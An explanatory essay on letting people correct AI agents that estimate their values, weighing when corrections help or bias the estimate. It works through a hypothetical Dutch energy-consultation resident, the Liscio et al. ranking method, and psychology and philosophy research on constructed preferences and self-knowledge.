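# Should People Correct an AI Agent While It Estimates Their Values?

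## How does an AI agent estimate someone's values, and where can that person correct it?

An AI agent can estimate a person's values from the choices they make, the reasons they give, or the way they talk. Researchers have built such agents for public consultations, article and film recommendations, and chatbots that get to know their users. The estimates contain mistakes, and the participant, whose values the agent is estimating, is the obvious person to catch them. Whether the participant should do so during the questioning is less clear, because seeing the agent's account of them may change their later answers.

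Suppose a city asks residents which energy policies it should fund, and one resident supports a subsidy for solar panels. Earlier supporters of the subsidy mostly talked about the environment, so the agent infers that this resident values sustainability. The resident then says they support it because panels cut the electricity bill. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case and gives two explanations for the conflict. The agent may have made a mistake, for instance by misclassifying the resident's words. Or the resident may be inconsistent, as people are when they don't act on a value they hold. A correction, in which the resident directly tells the agent that it has something wrong, works well if the agent made a mistake. If the resident is inconsistent, the agent has nothing to fix, but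 the feedback may sound exactly the same.

### Values, rankings and estimates

Picking the subsidy over another policy expresses a preference. A value is more general. It is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as fairness, security or independence. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) distinguish values from preferences (what someone selects over something else) and from beliefs (what someone takes to be true). Values are hard to estimate mainly because one value can lead to many preferences, and one preference can come from several values.

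A value ranking puts a person's values in order of importance. Liscio and colleagues define it as a relation $\succeq$ over a set of values, where $a \succeq b$ means that the person ranks $a$ at least as high as $b$. The relation is transitive, so if $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq c$, then $a \succeq c$. It is also total, so for any two values at least one of $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq a$ holds, and both hold in a tie. This is a strong requirement, because a person who sees no way to compare loyalty to family with fairness to strangers can at best rank them as tied, which means they are equally important. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt total orders as a first step.

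Elicitation means getting a person to reveal their preferences or values through questions, choices or conversation. The estimate is the agent's current account of those preferences or values, which may be a ranking, a set of numerical weights or a written profile.

The agent also needs a list of values to estimate. Many researchers take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges 19 values in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, while pursuing a value tends to hinder those on the opposite side.

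| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | dependability and caring towards one's own group; tolerance; concern for equality and justice; protection of nature |
| Border with conservation | humility |
| Conservation | not upsetting others; following rules; tradition; safety of society; personal safety |
| Border with self-enhancement | face (one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | control of resources; dominance over people; achievement |
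| Border with openness to change | hedonism |
| Openness to change | stimulation; freedom of action; freedom of thought |

Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, measures all 19 values. Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits of other people, three for each value, and mark how much each person resembles them. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one item: "It is important to her to care for nature." Most people finish in four to eight minutes. Reliability, which measures how well the items for one value agree with each other, averages 0.72 out of 1 but falls as low as 0.48, so the scores for some values are noisy.

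Schwartz chose portraits on the assumption that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even when they have no abstract conception of them. An agent relies on the same ability when it shows a participant its estimate and asks whether it is right. However, the agent presents its portrait as a description of the participant, while the questionnaire describes strangers and asks respondents how similar they are to them.

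The choice of value list also limits what a person can express in a correction. Our resident's wish for a lower electricity bill has no obvious place in Schwartz's circle, where the nearest entry is control of resources, a value about power. Liscio and colleagues used a list that annotators had compiled from residents' comments in a Dutch energy consultation, and it included cost-effectiveness.

### What the evidence leaves open

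Choices are the traditional evidence. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from the standard model, in which the probability that a person picks option $a$ over option $b$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot\delta}}$$

Here $\delta$ lists how the two options differ on each feature, and $\theta$ lists the weights the person puts on those features. Suppose the solar subsidy beats its rival by one unit on sustainability and one unit on savings. Then $\theta\cdot\delta$ equals 2 for a resident who cares only about sustainability, with weights (2, 0), for one who cares only about savings, (0, 2), and for one who cares about both, (1, 1). All three pick the subsidy with probability 0.88, so their votes can't be used to tell them apart. A choice between a green tariff and a cheaper ordinary one can distinguish them because it requires a tradeoff between sustainability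 and savings. The same three residents pick the green tariff with probabilities 0.88, 0.12 and 0.5. Real options differ on many more features, potentially thousands, and habits, impulses and constraints also affect what people pick.

A stated reason narrows this down. Liscio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means giving it weight when deliberating. If the resident weighed values before voting, those values should appear in the reason. But the resident may not have weighed them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, and on that view people may come up with their reasons afterwards. Reasons can also be incomplete. A resident who mentions only the bill may care about the climate too, but think it too obvious to write down.

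Casual conversation gives the agent the most material, but the agent has the least control over what comes up. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot over several weeks, then had a language model use the logs to fill in the PVQ-RR values questionnaire for each person. The model's answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants objected that the model gave too much weight to whatever they had happened to mention, missed cultural nuance and relied on stereotypes.

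An agent can mistake a person's silence about a value for indifference to it. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that rates the values people express in their existing chat histories. In pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up, until the researchers added a "no data" option. People also present themselves differently to different people. Among 18 participants, the profiles varied enough between relationships that a classifier could match an unseen conversation to the right chat partner at twice the odds of chance. Koo and colleagues do not treat any single profile as the authentic one. An agent that sees only someone's work messages has to guess how much carries over to the rest of their life.

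Directed questions give the agent back some control. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in which a language model receives a description of the task and the exchange so far, then writes the next question. In the open-ended version, a question might be about the participant's hobbies and why they enjoy them. After five minutes, the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, uses the transcript to predict how the participant will judge new cases.

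In experiments with 388 participants, GATE's open-ended questions led to better predictions than participants' own written descriptions of what they wanted, both for recommending articles and for judging whether email addresses were well formed. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description. The two methods did about equally well on the task closest to values, which was predicting when participants thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Even there, the model was predicting judgments about one kind of act, rather than what a person holds important across situations.

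### Four places to correct the agent

The resident can correct how the agent read one answer. Suppose the resident wrote that the panels would pay for themselves in eight years, and the agent labelled this "sustainability". The resident can change the label to "cost". Liscio and colleagues build their method around this kind of correction, in which the agent asks whether it has attached the right values to a reason. The agent then recomputes the resident's estimate with only that label changed. But their method also uses the new label to train the text classifier, so one person's correction can change how the agent reads everyone else's answers.

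The agent may instead have read every word correctly but drawn the wrong inference from a choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct this kind of error. After each choice between two films, or between two actions in a moral dilemma, participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested, on topics such as emotional depth or humour. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". Our resident could similarly remove "sustainability" from beneath the vote for the subsidy without changing the vote.

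Correcting the overall profile is quicker because the resident only has to move cost above sustainability in the ranking. Liscio and colleagues suggest this as a future extension. This kind of correction is harder for the agent to use, because the resident has rejected the conclusion without identifying the evidence that led to it. The agent's model still counts the vote for the subsidy towards sustainability, and the next similar vote will push the ranking back unless the agent gives the correction some lasting weight.

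The participant may also change an earlier choice. Seeing cost ranked first, the resident might decide they should have voted for a cheaper policy. Liscio and colleagues would offer this option, as part of a process of self-reflection, after the participant confirms that the agent read the reason correctly. This is a correction only in a loose sense, because the agent made no mistake and the participant is changing the evidence. If the agent overwrites the old vote, it loses its record of what the resident chose before seeing the estimate.

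The simplest alternative is to allow no correction. GATE's participants answered questions and then judged the test cases, but they had no estimate to dispute, so anything the model had misunderstood went uncorrected.

Another option is to have outsiders correct the agent. Liscio and colleagues tested their method this way, using annotators' labels in place of answers from the residents. Outsiders have no self-image to protect and no further questions of their own to answer, but they disagree a great deal. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) had 1,079 people rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of the 19 values, after training and a qualifying test. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Epstein and colleagues point out that this measure understates agreement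 on posts that express very little. Still, for eight of the 19 values, how much raters held the value themselves predicted whether they saw it in a post, so an annotator who corrects the agent may be adding some of their own values. Two evaluators who compared the same pairs of values for the same Dutch residents agreed only 45% of the time, even though the residents had written reasons for specific votes, which should be easier to interpret than a stranger's post.

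### During the questions or after them

A correction made after the last question can change the agent's estimate and perhaps a past choice. An earlier correction can also change what the agent asks next and how the participant answers.

An agent like GATE writes each question from the exchange so far. Once the resident has said "cost", later questions may focus on bills and payback times and never cover the landscape or the neighbours. Models also differ in which information they prefer to seek, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how these preferences shape a sequence of questions. When Li and colleagues let people chat freely with the model, it sometimes got sidetracked by the latest reply and lost track of the main task, so they restricted it to set types of question. A correction made in conversation becomes the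 latest reply, so even a true one can crowd out questions that the agent should have asked.

The effect of corrections on later answers is separate from their effect on later questions, and the film experiment isolates it fairly well. Participants made corrections after every choice, but the agent did not use them to select the next pair of films, so the corrections could not influence later questions. Correcting could still affect later answers, because before the tenth choice a participant in either correcting group had already read 27 statements about their own taste.

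Correction at the end avoids both effects. Participants give every answer blind, before they see the estimate, and researchers can compare the estimate with and without the correction. Koo and colleagues used this order, asking participants to record how they thought their values differed between relationships before seeing any output. Some participants later reconsidered their self-assessments, but their first answers were still available for comparison. The drawback is that the agent may already have used all its questions on a misunderstanding.

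That drawback is the main argument for correcting early. The resident knows more than the agent about why they backed the subsidy, and an error at the second question can misdirect the next ten. A few words from the resident may settle what the agent would otherwise need many more votes to infer. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that edits improved predictions most when the agent had seen few choices, as is the case early in any session. Early correction is also a matter of fairness, because a person whose profile will affect how others treat them has some claim to object while an objection can still change what the agent asks.

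However, each time the agent shows its estimate, it gives the participant something to agree with. "You value sustainability" is plausible and rather flattering, and a resident with no settled view may accept it and then vote to match. Those votes would then support the estimate partly because the estimate had caused them. The participant's approval of the estimate would not reveal this problem. In the film experiment, people who affirmed or removed statements preferred the resulting profiles, although those profiles predicted their choices no better than profiles without the edits. Participants may also feel pressure to stay consistent with their own corrections. A resident who says "cost" once to correct the estimate may feel bound to keep choosing the cheap option, and the later votes alone would not let the agent distinguish that resident from one who cared about cost all along.

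## What would it mean for the estimate to be right?

An estimate is valid to the degree that it captures the values its designers want it to capture. But designers can want different things, and a correction that moves the estimate closer to one can move it further from another.

### Three targets

Suppose our resident has voted on twenty energy policies and usually picked the cheaper one, so the agent ranks cost above sustainability. The resident objects because they think of themselves as someone who puts the climate first, and they move sustainability to the top.

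If the agent is trying to estimate the resident's current dispositions, meaning whatever drives their choices now, the correction probably hasn't improved the estimate. In the choice model from the previous section, these dispositions are the weights $\theta$. Suppose weights of 0.5 on sustainability and 1.5 on savings fit the twenty votes best. A green tariff beats the ordinary one by one unit on sustainability and loses by one unit on savings, so the model predicts a 27% chance that the resident picks it. If the agent takes the correction at face value and swaps the two weights, the prediction becomes 73%. But if the resident keeps voting as before, they will pick the green tariff about a quarter of the time, so the new prediction will be far too high.

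The agent might instead be trying to estimate the resident's reflective values, the ranking they would settle on after learning more, noticing where their commitments conflict and thinking it over. Perhaps the resident would look back at the twenty votes and decide that they had put the monthly bill ahead of something they care about more. In that case the same correction brought the estimate closer to their reflective values but further from their dispositions. Reflective values are hard to determine because the reflection hasn't happened yet. The same resident might also reach a different ranking after an evening with a climate scientist than after an evening with a neighbour who can't afford heating.

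The last possible target is a description that the resident accepts. Letting the resident correct the estimate achieves this almost by definition. Acceptance matters for fairness, but a resident can accept a description that matches neither how they choose nor what they would think on reflection.

The right target depends on what the estimate is for. A power company forecasting how many homes will take the green tariff needs to estimate residents' dispositions. A council deciding what its energy policy should achieve has more reason to care about reflective values, because residents may vote out of habit or because money is tight this month. If the agent misread "the panels pay for themselves" as a remark about the environment, fixing the label should help whichever target the designers chose. Corrections are harder to judge when the agent read everything correctly and the resident still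 disagrees with the estimate.

### What each test can detect

Nobody can compare an estimate of someone's values directly with the values themselves. Schwarz and Bohner, in *The Construction of Attitudes* (2001), make this point about attitudes, which researchers have to infer from what people report and do. Those reports and actions are also the only evidence available for testing an estimate of someone's values.

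One test is whether the agent can predict held-out choices, which the participant made but the agent did not use to build the estimate. If it predicts them well, it has learned something about the participant's dispositions, but it may not have learned why they choose as they do. An agent that confuses the previous section's three supporters of the solar subsidy will still pass any test made up of similar votes. Even a perfect estimate will miss some choices. If someone backs the subsidy with probability 0.88, an agent that knows their exact weights and predicts their support will still be wrong 12% of the time. And held-out choices can't show that an estimate of reflective values is wrong, because people don't always choose as they would on reflection.

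Researchers can also compare the estimate with a questionnaire, as Yun and colleagues did with the PVQ-RR. This puts the estimate on a standard scale, but the questionnaire has errors of its own. In classical test theory, the correlation between a noisy score and the true quantity it measures is the square root of the score's reliability. At the PVQ-RR's average reliability of 0.72, a perfect estimate would correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.85. For the value it measures least reliably, the correlation would be about 0.69. More seriously, the estimate and the questionnaire can share an error. A participant who wants to look generous will do so both on the questionnaire and in conversation with the agent, so the two will agree even if both are wrong.

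A retest asks the same questions later and checks whether the answers or the estimate stay the same. Stability is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that always misreads "cost" as "sustainability" will repeat the same mistake. Instability is just as hard to interpret. Under the choice model, a resident with fixed weights who picks the subsidy with probability 0.88 will give different answers on two occasions 21% of the time ($2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12$). When the options are evenly matched, the answers will differ half the time.

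Endorsement, a participant's statement that an estimate describes them well, is the easiest test to run and the only one that directly measures whether they accept the description. It can catch gross errors that the other tests miss, such as a value the agent inferred from a sarcastic remark. It is much less informative once the participant has edited the estimate.

### Why approval proves little after an edit

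Suppose the resident rates the original profile 4 out of 7, moves sustainability to the top, and rates the new profile 6. Most of the increase shows that the resident agrees with what they just told the agent. The rating would have risen in the same way if they had made the edit only to look public-spirited. The researcher has used the same opinion to build the estimate and to check it.

This test isn't completely circular, because the rating could stay low if the agent applied the edit badly or if the resident disliked something that followed from it. For instance, a profile that ranks sustainability first might imply support for a fuel tax that the resident opposes. Endorsement is therefore more informative when researchers ask for it before any editing, or ask about consequences that the participant did not edit. An approval rating for the finished profile is poor evidence of accuracy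 on its own, since approval and predictive accuracy diverged in the film experiment.

Held-out choices are an independent check on a participant's profile only if the participant made them without having seen the profile, even when the choice is about something else, such as a tariff.

### Measuring a value can strengthen it

Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, gave a general reason to distrust tests that come after the questioning. They argued that a question can create the attitude it is supposed to measure. Someone with no stored answer works one out on the spot and remembers it. The person will then use that answer to respond to a later question, or to decide what to do, if it comes to mind easily and seems more relevant than whatever else comes to mind. The researcher then finds that the measured attitude "predicts" the later behaviour.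 Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity, because the measurement has produced some of the evidence for its own accuracy.

Our resident may never have thought about whether cost or climate matters more to them. When the agent asks, they say "climate". Ten minutes later the green tariff comes up, and they remember their answer and choose the tariff. The agent's estimate then passes a held-out test that it might have failed if the tariff question had come first.

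Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz measured the size of such effects among shoppers in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005). They compared people who had answered a survey about their purchase intentions with people who had not. Because the second group's intentions were unknown, they used data from the surveyed shoppers to predict both groups' intentions before any survey, then looked at what each group bought. Across three large field studies, the correlation between these earlier intentions and later purchases was on average 58% greater among surveyed shoppers. An increase of that size would raise a correlation of 0.19, for example, to 0.30.

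The surveyed shoppers acted more in line with intentions they apparently already had, so the survey may have helped them do what they wanted. The 0.30 still misleads anyone who uses it to forecast what unsurveyed shoppers will do. Feldman and Lynch's stronger possibility, that the question creates an attitude where there was none, would be worse for an agent because its estimate would have had nothing to match. Neither work tested an agent that shows people an estimate of their values. Showing one probably adds to the effect, since the participant doesn't even have to work out an answer, but that is an extrapolation from surveys.

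### Are there values there to find?

Feldman and Lynch's argument assumes that people often lack a stored answer. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 review of the evidence for such preferences, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

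Slovic explains the reversal by how people approach the two tasks. When setting a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little, whereas when choosing, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. The reversal also occurs with options that involve something closer to values. In one experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but to put a higher price on the upgrade, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. An agent that asked those people to choose would rank the environment higher than one that asked them for prices would, even if both recorded the answers accurately.

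*Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 article by the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff, describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, people have a worked-out position on whatever a researcher might ask. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive everything else when asked. Many cases lie in between. A researcher who wrongly assumes worked-out positions will record answers that mean little, while one who wrongly assumes that people need help may talk them out of views they already had. An agent that silently records answers runs the first risk, and one that shows its estimate runs the second.

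Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, likewise describe people as building specific preferences from more basic values. This could partly help an agent that estimates values, because the values could stay stable while the votes change. But the agent usually needs a ranking, and a resident who cares firmly about both the climate and the bill may have to construct one, having never decided how much of one they would give up for the other.

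The economist Charles Plott defended the opposing view. His discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (Plott, 1996), holds that people have coherent preferences but don't reveal them reliably in unfamiliar tasks. With practice and enough at stake, they work out what they want, and their choices become stable. Plott knew the casino results well. In 1979, he and David Grether had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, using real incentives and a long list of controls. But Slovic also reports two later experiments that did eliminate them, in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

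What happened in those markets fits Plott's hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because someone with no underlying preference would also learn to be consistent under heavy penalties. And the resident faces no market penalty for ranking fairness above security on Monday and below it on Thursday. So even if practice reveals preferences between bets, people may get little of the relevant practice with values.

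Blind answers are free of the agent's influence whether Plott or Slovic is right, but the disagreement affects how much weight to give them. If Plott is right, the earliest blind answers are also the least considered, and a participant who changes their vote after seeing the estimate may be discovering what they already wanted. If Slovic is right, the new vote reflects another constructed preference, which the estimate helped shape. A study could test this by showing similar participants different estimates and letting them continue for a long time. The groups' votes should converge if participants are discovering their preferences, but could stay different if they are constructing them.

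Slovic holds that a constructed preference can be more or less defensible depending on how the person arrived at it, and he favours procedures that make the tradeoffs explicit. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes an early attempt with members of the West German public, in two forums on long-term energy policy. A formal procedure broke the problem into separate objectives and weighed them, and the resulting values conflicted substantially with participants' informal judgments. Participants were eager to resolve the conflict. That eagerness makes people willing to correct an agent, but the agent can't tell from it whether they should revise the formal weights or their informal judgments.

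### How much moral judgments move without correction

If participants change their answers after correcting an agent, some of them would have changed anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline in *Moral Change or Noise*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

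When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings, so 20% is over halfway to guessing. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more divided.

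Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue that this is more than random noise, because people's answers were less stable when they found the comparison harder, used more features or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because the standard choice model, with weights that never change, also predicts that people will waver most when the options are nearly tied. Their other result is harder to explain by noise alone. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The trend was slight, with a rank correlation of −0.12, but random error should be no larger after a week than after two days.

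Predictions were also less accurate for the 153 people who were unstable both in their answers and in their fitted models than for the 147 who were stable in both. Neural networks trained on one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A small language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, and its error rate was 5 points higher for the unstable group.

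Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an agent should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need people's reasons as well. This is a good argument for letting participants give the agent feedback, though it depends on how well they know their own reasons.

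### How far people are authorities on their own values

If someone sincerely tells you what they believe or want, you don't normally ask for evidence. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Donald Davidson, in *First Person Authority* (1984), traced it to language. A listener has to interpret a speaker's words and may misunderstand them, but the speaker can't be wrong in the same way about what they mean. This supports deferring to our resident about whether "pay for themselves" was a remark about money.

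Richard Moran gave a different defence in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When you ask someone whether they believe a war is coming, they think about the war rather than search their own mind. In answering, they make up their mind, and nobody else can do that for them. A resident who declares that the climate comes first may also be taking a position. If so, an agent that replies "your votes suggest otherwise" wrongly treats that position as a report on their past behaviour. Moran's argument is strongest for what a person is now prepared to stand by, and it doesn't show that they have special knowledge of why they voted as they did last week.

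The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were pessimistic on that question. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they described asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, much as an observer would. But they accepted that people know more than observers do about their own evaluations and plans. So "I care about the climate" could be reliable as an evaluation even when "I voted for the subsidy because I care about the climate" is a guess.

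The philosopher Quassim Cassam goes further in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He thinks philosophers built their case for first-person authority on trivial examples, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. He calls knowledge of your own values or character substantial self-knowledge. People can be wrong about it, may have motives to deceive themselves, often need evidence from their own conduct, and can be corrected by others. On Cassam's account, a resident who has always thought of themselves as green could learn something about their values from their own twenty votes for the cheaper policy.

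The kidney experiment gives some support for this. Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most consistent answers tended to use only a few features but said they used more, so their scores matched their choices less well than other people's did. The difference was only borderline significant and disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them, but consistent choosers were still not clearly better at describing how they chose.

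Interviews on the same topic show where these descriptions go wrong. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* as they worked through three kidney decisions. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and four changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then found themselves using it as a sign of quality of life. Two others reconsidered whether dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. No agent had shown any of them an estimate, so being asked for a reason was apparently enough to prompt these changes.

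Afterwards the interviewers described five general strategies and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Many chose the one that gives every feature a weight and adds them up, but they could say only that some features mattered more than others, not by how much. Many also mixed up the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy, though they were asked only about the first. The two correspond to current dispositions and reflective values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues learned more from the reasons participants gave for particular decisions. But the researchers did not test whether those reasons predicted new decisions better, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons for particular decisions.

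## What does one correction do to an estimate built from choices and reasons?

When people's reasons conflict with their choices, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reasons. Their method is simple enough that a reader can follow one correction by hand, from a resident's reply to the final ranking. They tested it on data from a real consultation, but the residents themselves never corrected anything.

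### The consultation

In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. It used Participatory Value Evaluation, an online system in which citizens weigh government policies against each other and explain their choices. Each of the 1,376 participating residents divided 100 points among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. The most popular option, with 29 points on average, was for the municipality to take the lead. Only 876 of the participants explained any of their choices in writing, giving 3,229 reasons in total.

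Four annotators looked for values in these reasons and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five of the most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone clearly takes charge of the energy system), cooperation, and self-determination (residents decide for themselves). These five account for 2,098 of the annotators' 4,433 labels, so the estimate leaves out more than half of them. One of the omitted values is the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which the annotators marked 185 times. A resident who cares about fair distribution can tell the agent that its label is wrong but can't supply the right one.

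### From points to a ranking

The agent uses a value-option matrix, $VO$, to track which values are relevant to each option for a given resident. The matrix has a row for each value and a column for each option, with a 1 where the value is relevant and a 0 where it isn't. Every resident starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever at least 20 reasons for an option, counted across all residents, mentioned the value.

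The agent then scores the values by multiplying the matrix by $C$, the list of points the resident gave to each option:

$$U = VO \times C$$

Each value simply receives the points from every option linked to it. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who divides their points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation in a few places | Energy storage | Supply the whole country | Score |
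|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for instance, gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80 points and comes second to cost. Cost is linked to every option, so it scores 100 however a resident divides the points. A ranking based on choices alone therefore always puts cost first or joint first, even though the choices carry no information about how much anyone cares about it.

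The other scores depend on the cutoff of 20 reasons. Cooperation came up in 17 reasons for large-scale generation, three too few for a link. An earlier version of the method did link the two, and with that link cooperation would tie with cost here at 100.

### How reasons override choices

The starting matrix reflects what residents wrote as a group, so it may be wrong about any one of them. A rule called MC adjusts it to the individual. When a resident's reason for an option mentions a value, the agent removes the option's links to every value currently ranked above that one, changing each 1 to a 0. It then recalculates the scores.

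The justification is Scheffler's view that people who value something give it weight when they deliberate. The earlier version, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this with Alice, who values online privacy. When she discusses careless use of social media with friends, she should bring up privacy. If she never treats privacy as a reason for doing anything, she probably doesn't value it. Even if she does value privacy, she may put social recognition first when she shares a photo of her conference talk.

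MC cuts a link when one short written reason omits a value, but a resident may have weighed cost carefully without writing it down. Cutting the link therefore requires a stronger premise than the plausible claim that Alice doesn't value privacy if she never considers it.

It is also unclear when MC should cut a link. Liscio and colleagues say the rule applies only to values that none of the resident's reasons mention, but their printed algorithm omits that condition. If a resident mentioned both cost and leadership in a reason, the algorithm would still cut cost's link to the option, because cost initially ranked above leadership.

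### Correcting one label

Suppose our resident divided their points as in the table and gave only one reason, which was for letting the market decide: "Let the companies take charge, they'll have to bring us along anyway." The agent focuses on "bring us along" and labels the reason "cooperation". The resident meant the part about taking charge, so they correct the label to "leadership". The points and starting scores are from the paper, but the reason and the correction are hypothetical.

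Before the correction, only cost ranks above cooperation. MC therefore removes the link between cost and the market option, which lowers cost's score from 100 points to 70. Cooperation keeps its 80 points and now ranks first.

After the correction, the agent starts again from the original matrix. Cost, cooperation and nature all rank above leadership. Nature had no link to the market option, so only cost and cooperation lose points, 30 each. Cooperation falls to 50 points and moves from first place to fourth.

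The same calculation for all five possible labels reveals something odd:

| Label on the reason | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

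Because MC can only remove links, the resident gets the same estimate whether they correct the label to "leadership" or to "nature and landscape". Leadership stays at 60 points after the resident names it, and rises one place only because cooperation falls below it. Nature would gain nothing from the 30 points on the market option even if the resident said nature was their only reason for assigning them. So the agent learns that cooperation was the wrong label but makes little use of the label the resident gives in its place.

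Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their rules only turn ones into zeros. Their full method reduced the average number of links in a resident's matrix from 21 to about 16. They warn that removing links could be a problem if the matrix had few to begin with, or if the agent used the method over several sessions.

### How far the ranking moves

The Kemeny distance measures how much two rankings differ. For rankings $A$ and $B$ of $n$ values, it is

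$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|a_{jk}-b_{jk}|$$

where $a_{jk}$ is 1 if $A$ puts value $j$ above value $k$, −1 if it puts $j$ below $k$, and 0 if they tie, and $b_{jk}$ does the same for $B$. In practice, a pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put them in opposite orders, and 1 if they tie in only one of the rankings. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

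Correcting "cooperation" to "leadership" moves the ranking by 6. Cooperation was above cost, nature and leadership, and is now below all three, while the order of the other seven pairs doesn't change. The size of the change depends heavily on how many points the misread reason received. If the agent had made the same mistake about the resident's reason for letting the municipality lead, which received 10 points, the correction would move the ranking by only 1.

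The change would probably be smaller than 6 for most residents. Liscio and colleagues trained a text classifier on all the annotated reasons, then compared rankings based on its labels with rankings based on the annotators' labels. The average distance was 1.88, with a standard deviation of 2.88. Since distances can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that many rankings barely changed while a few changed a lot. But the classifier was trained on these same reasons, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

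### Choosing whom to ask

If mistakes matter a great deal for a few people and hardly at all for the rest, the agent should look for those few. Not everyone will have time to answer further questions either. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the residents whose choices and reasons disagree most. The agent ranks each resident's values twice, once from the points alone and once by counting how many of the resident's reasons mention each value. It then asks the residents with the largest Kemeny distance between the two rankings whether it has labelled their reasons correctly. The classifier learns from their replies before the agent chooses the next group.

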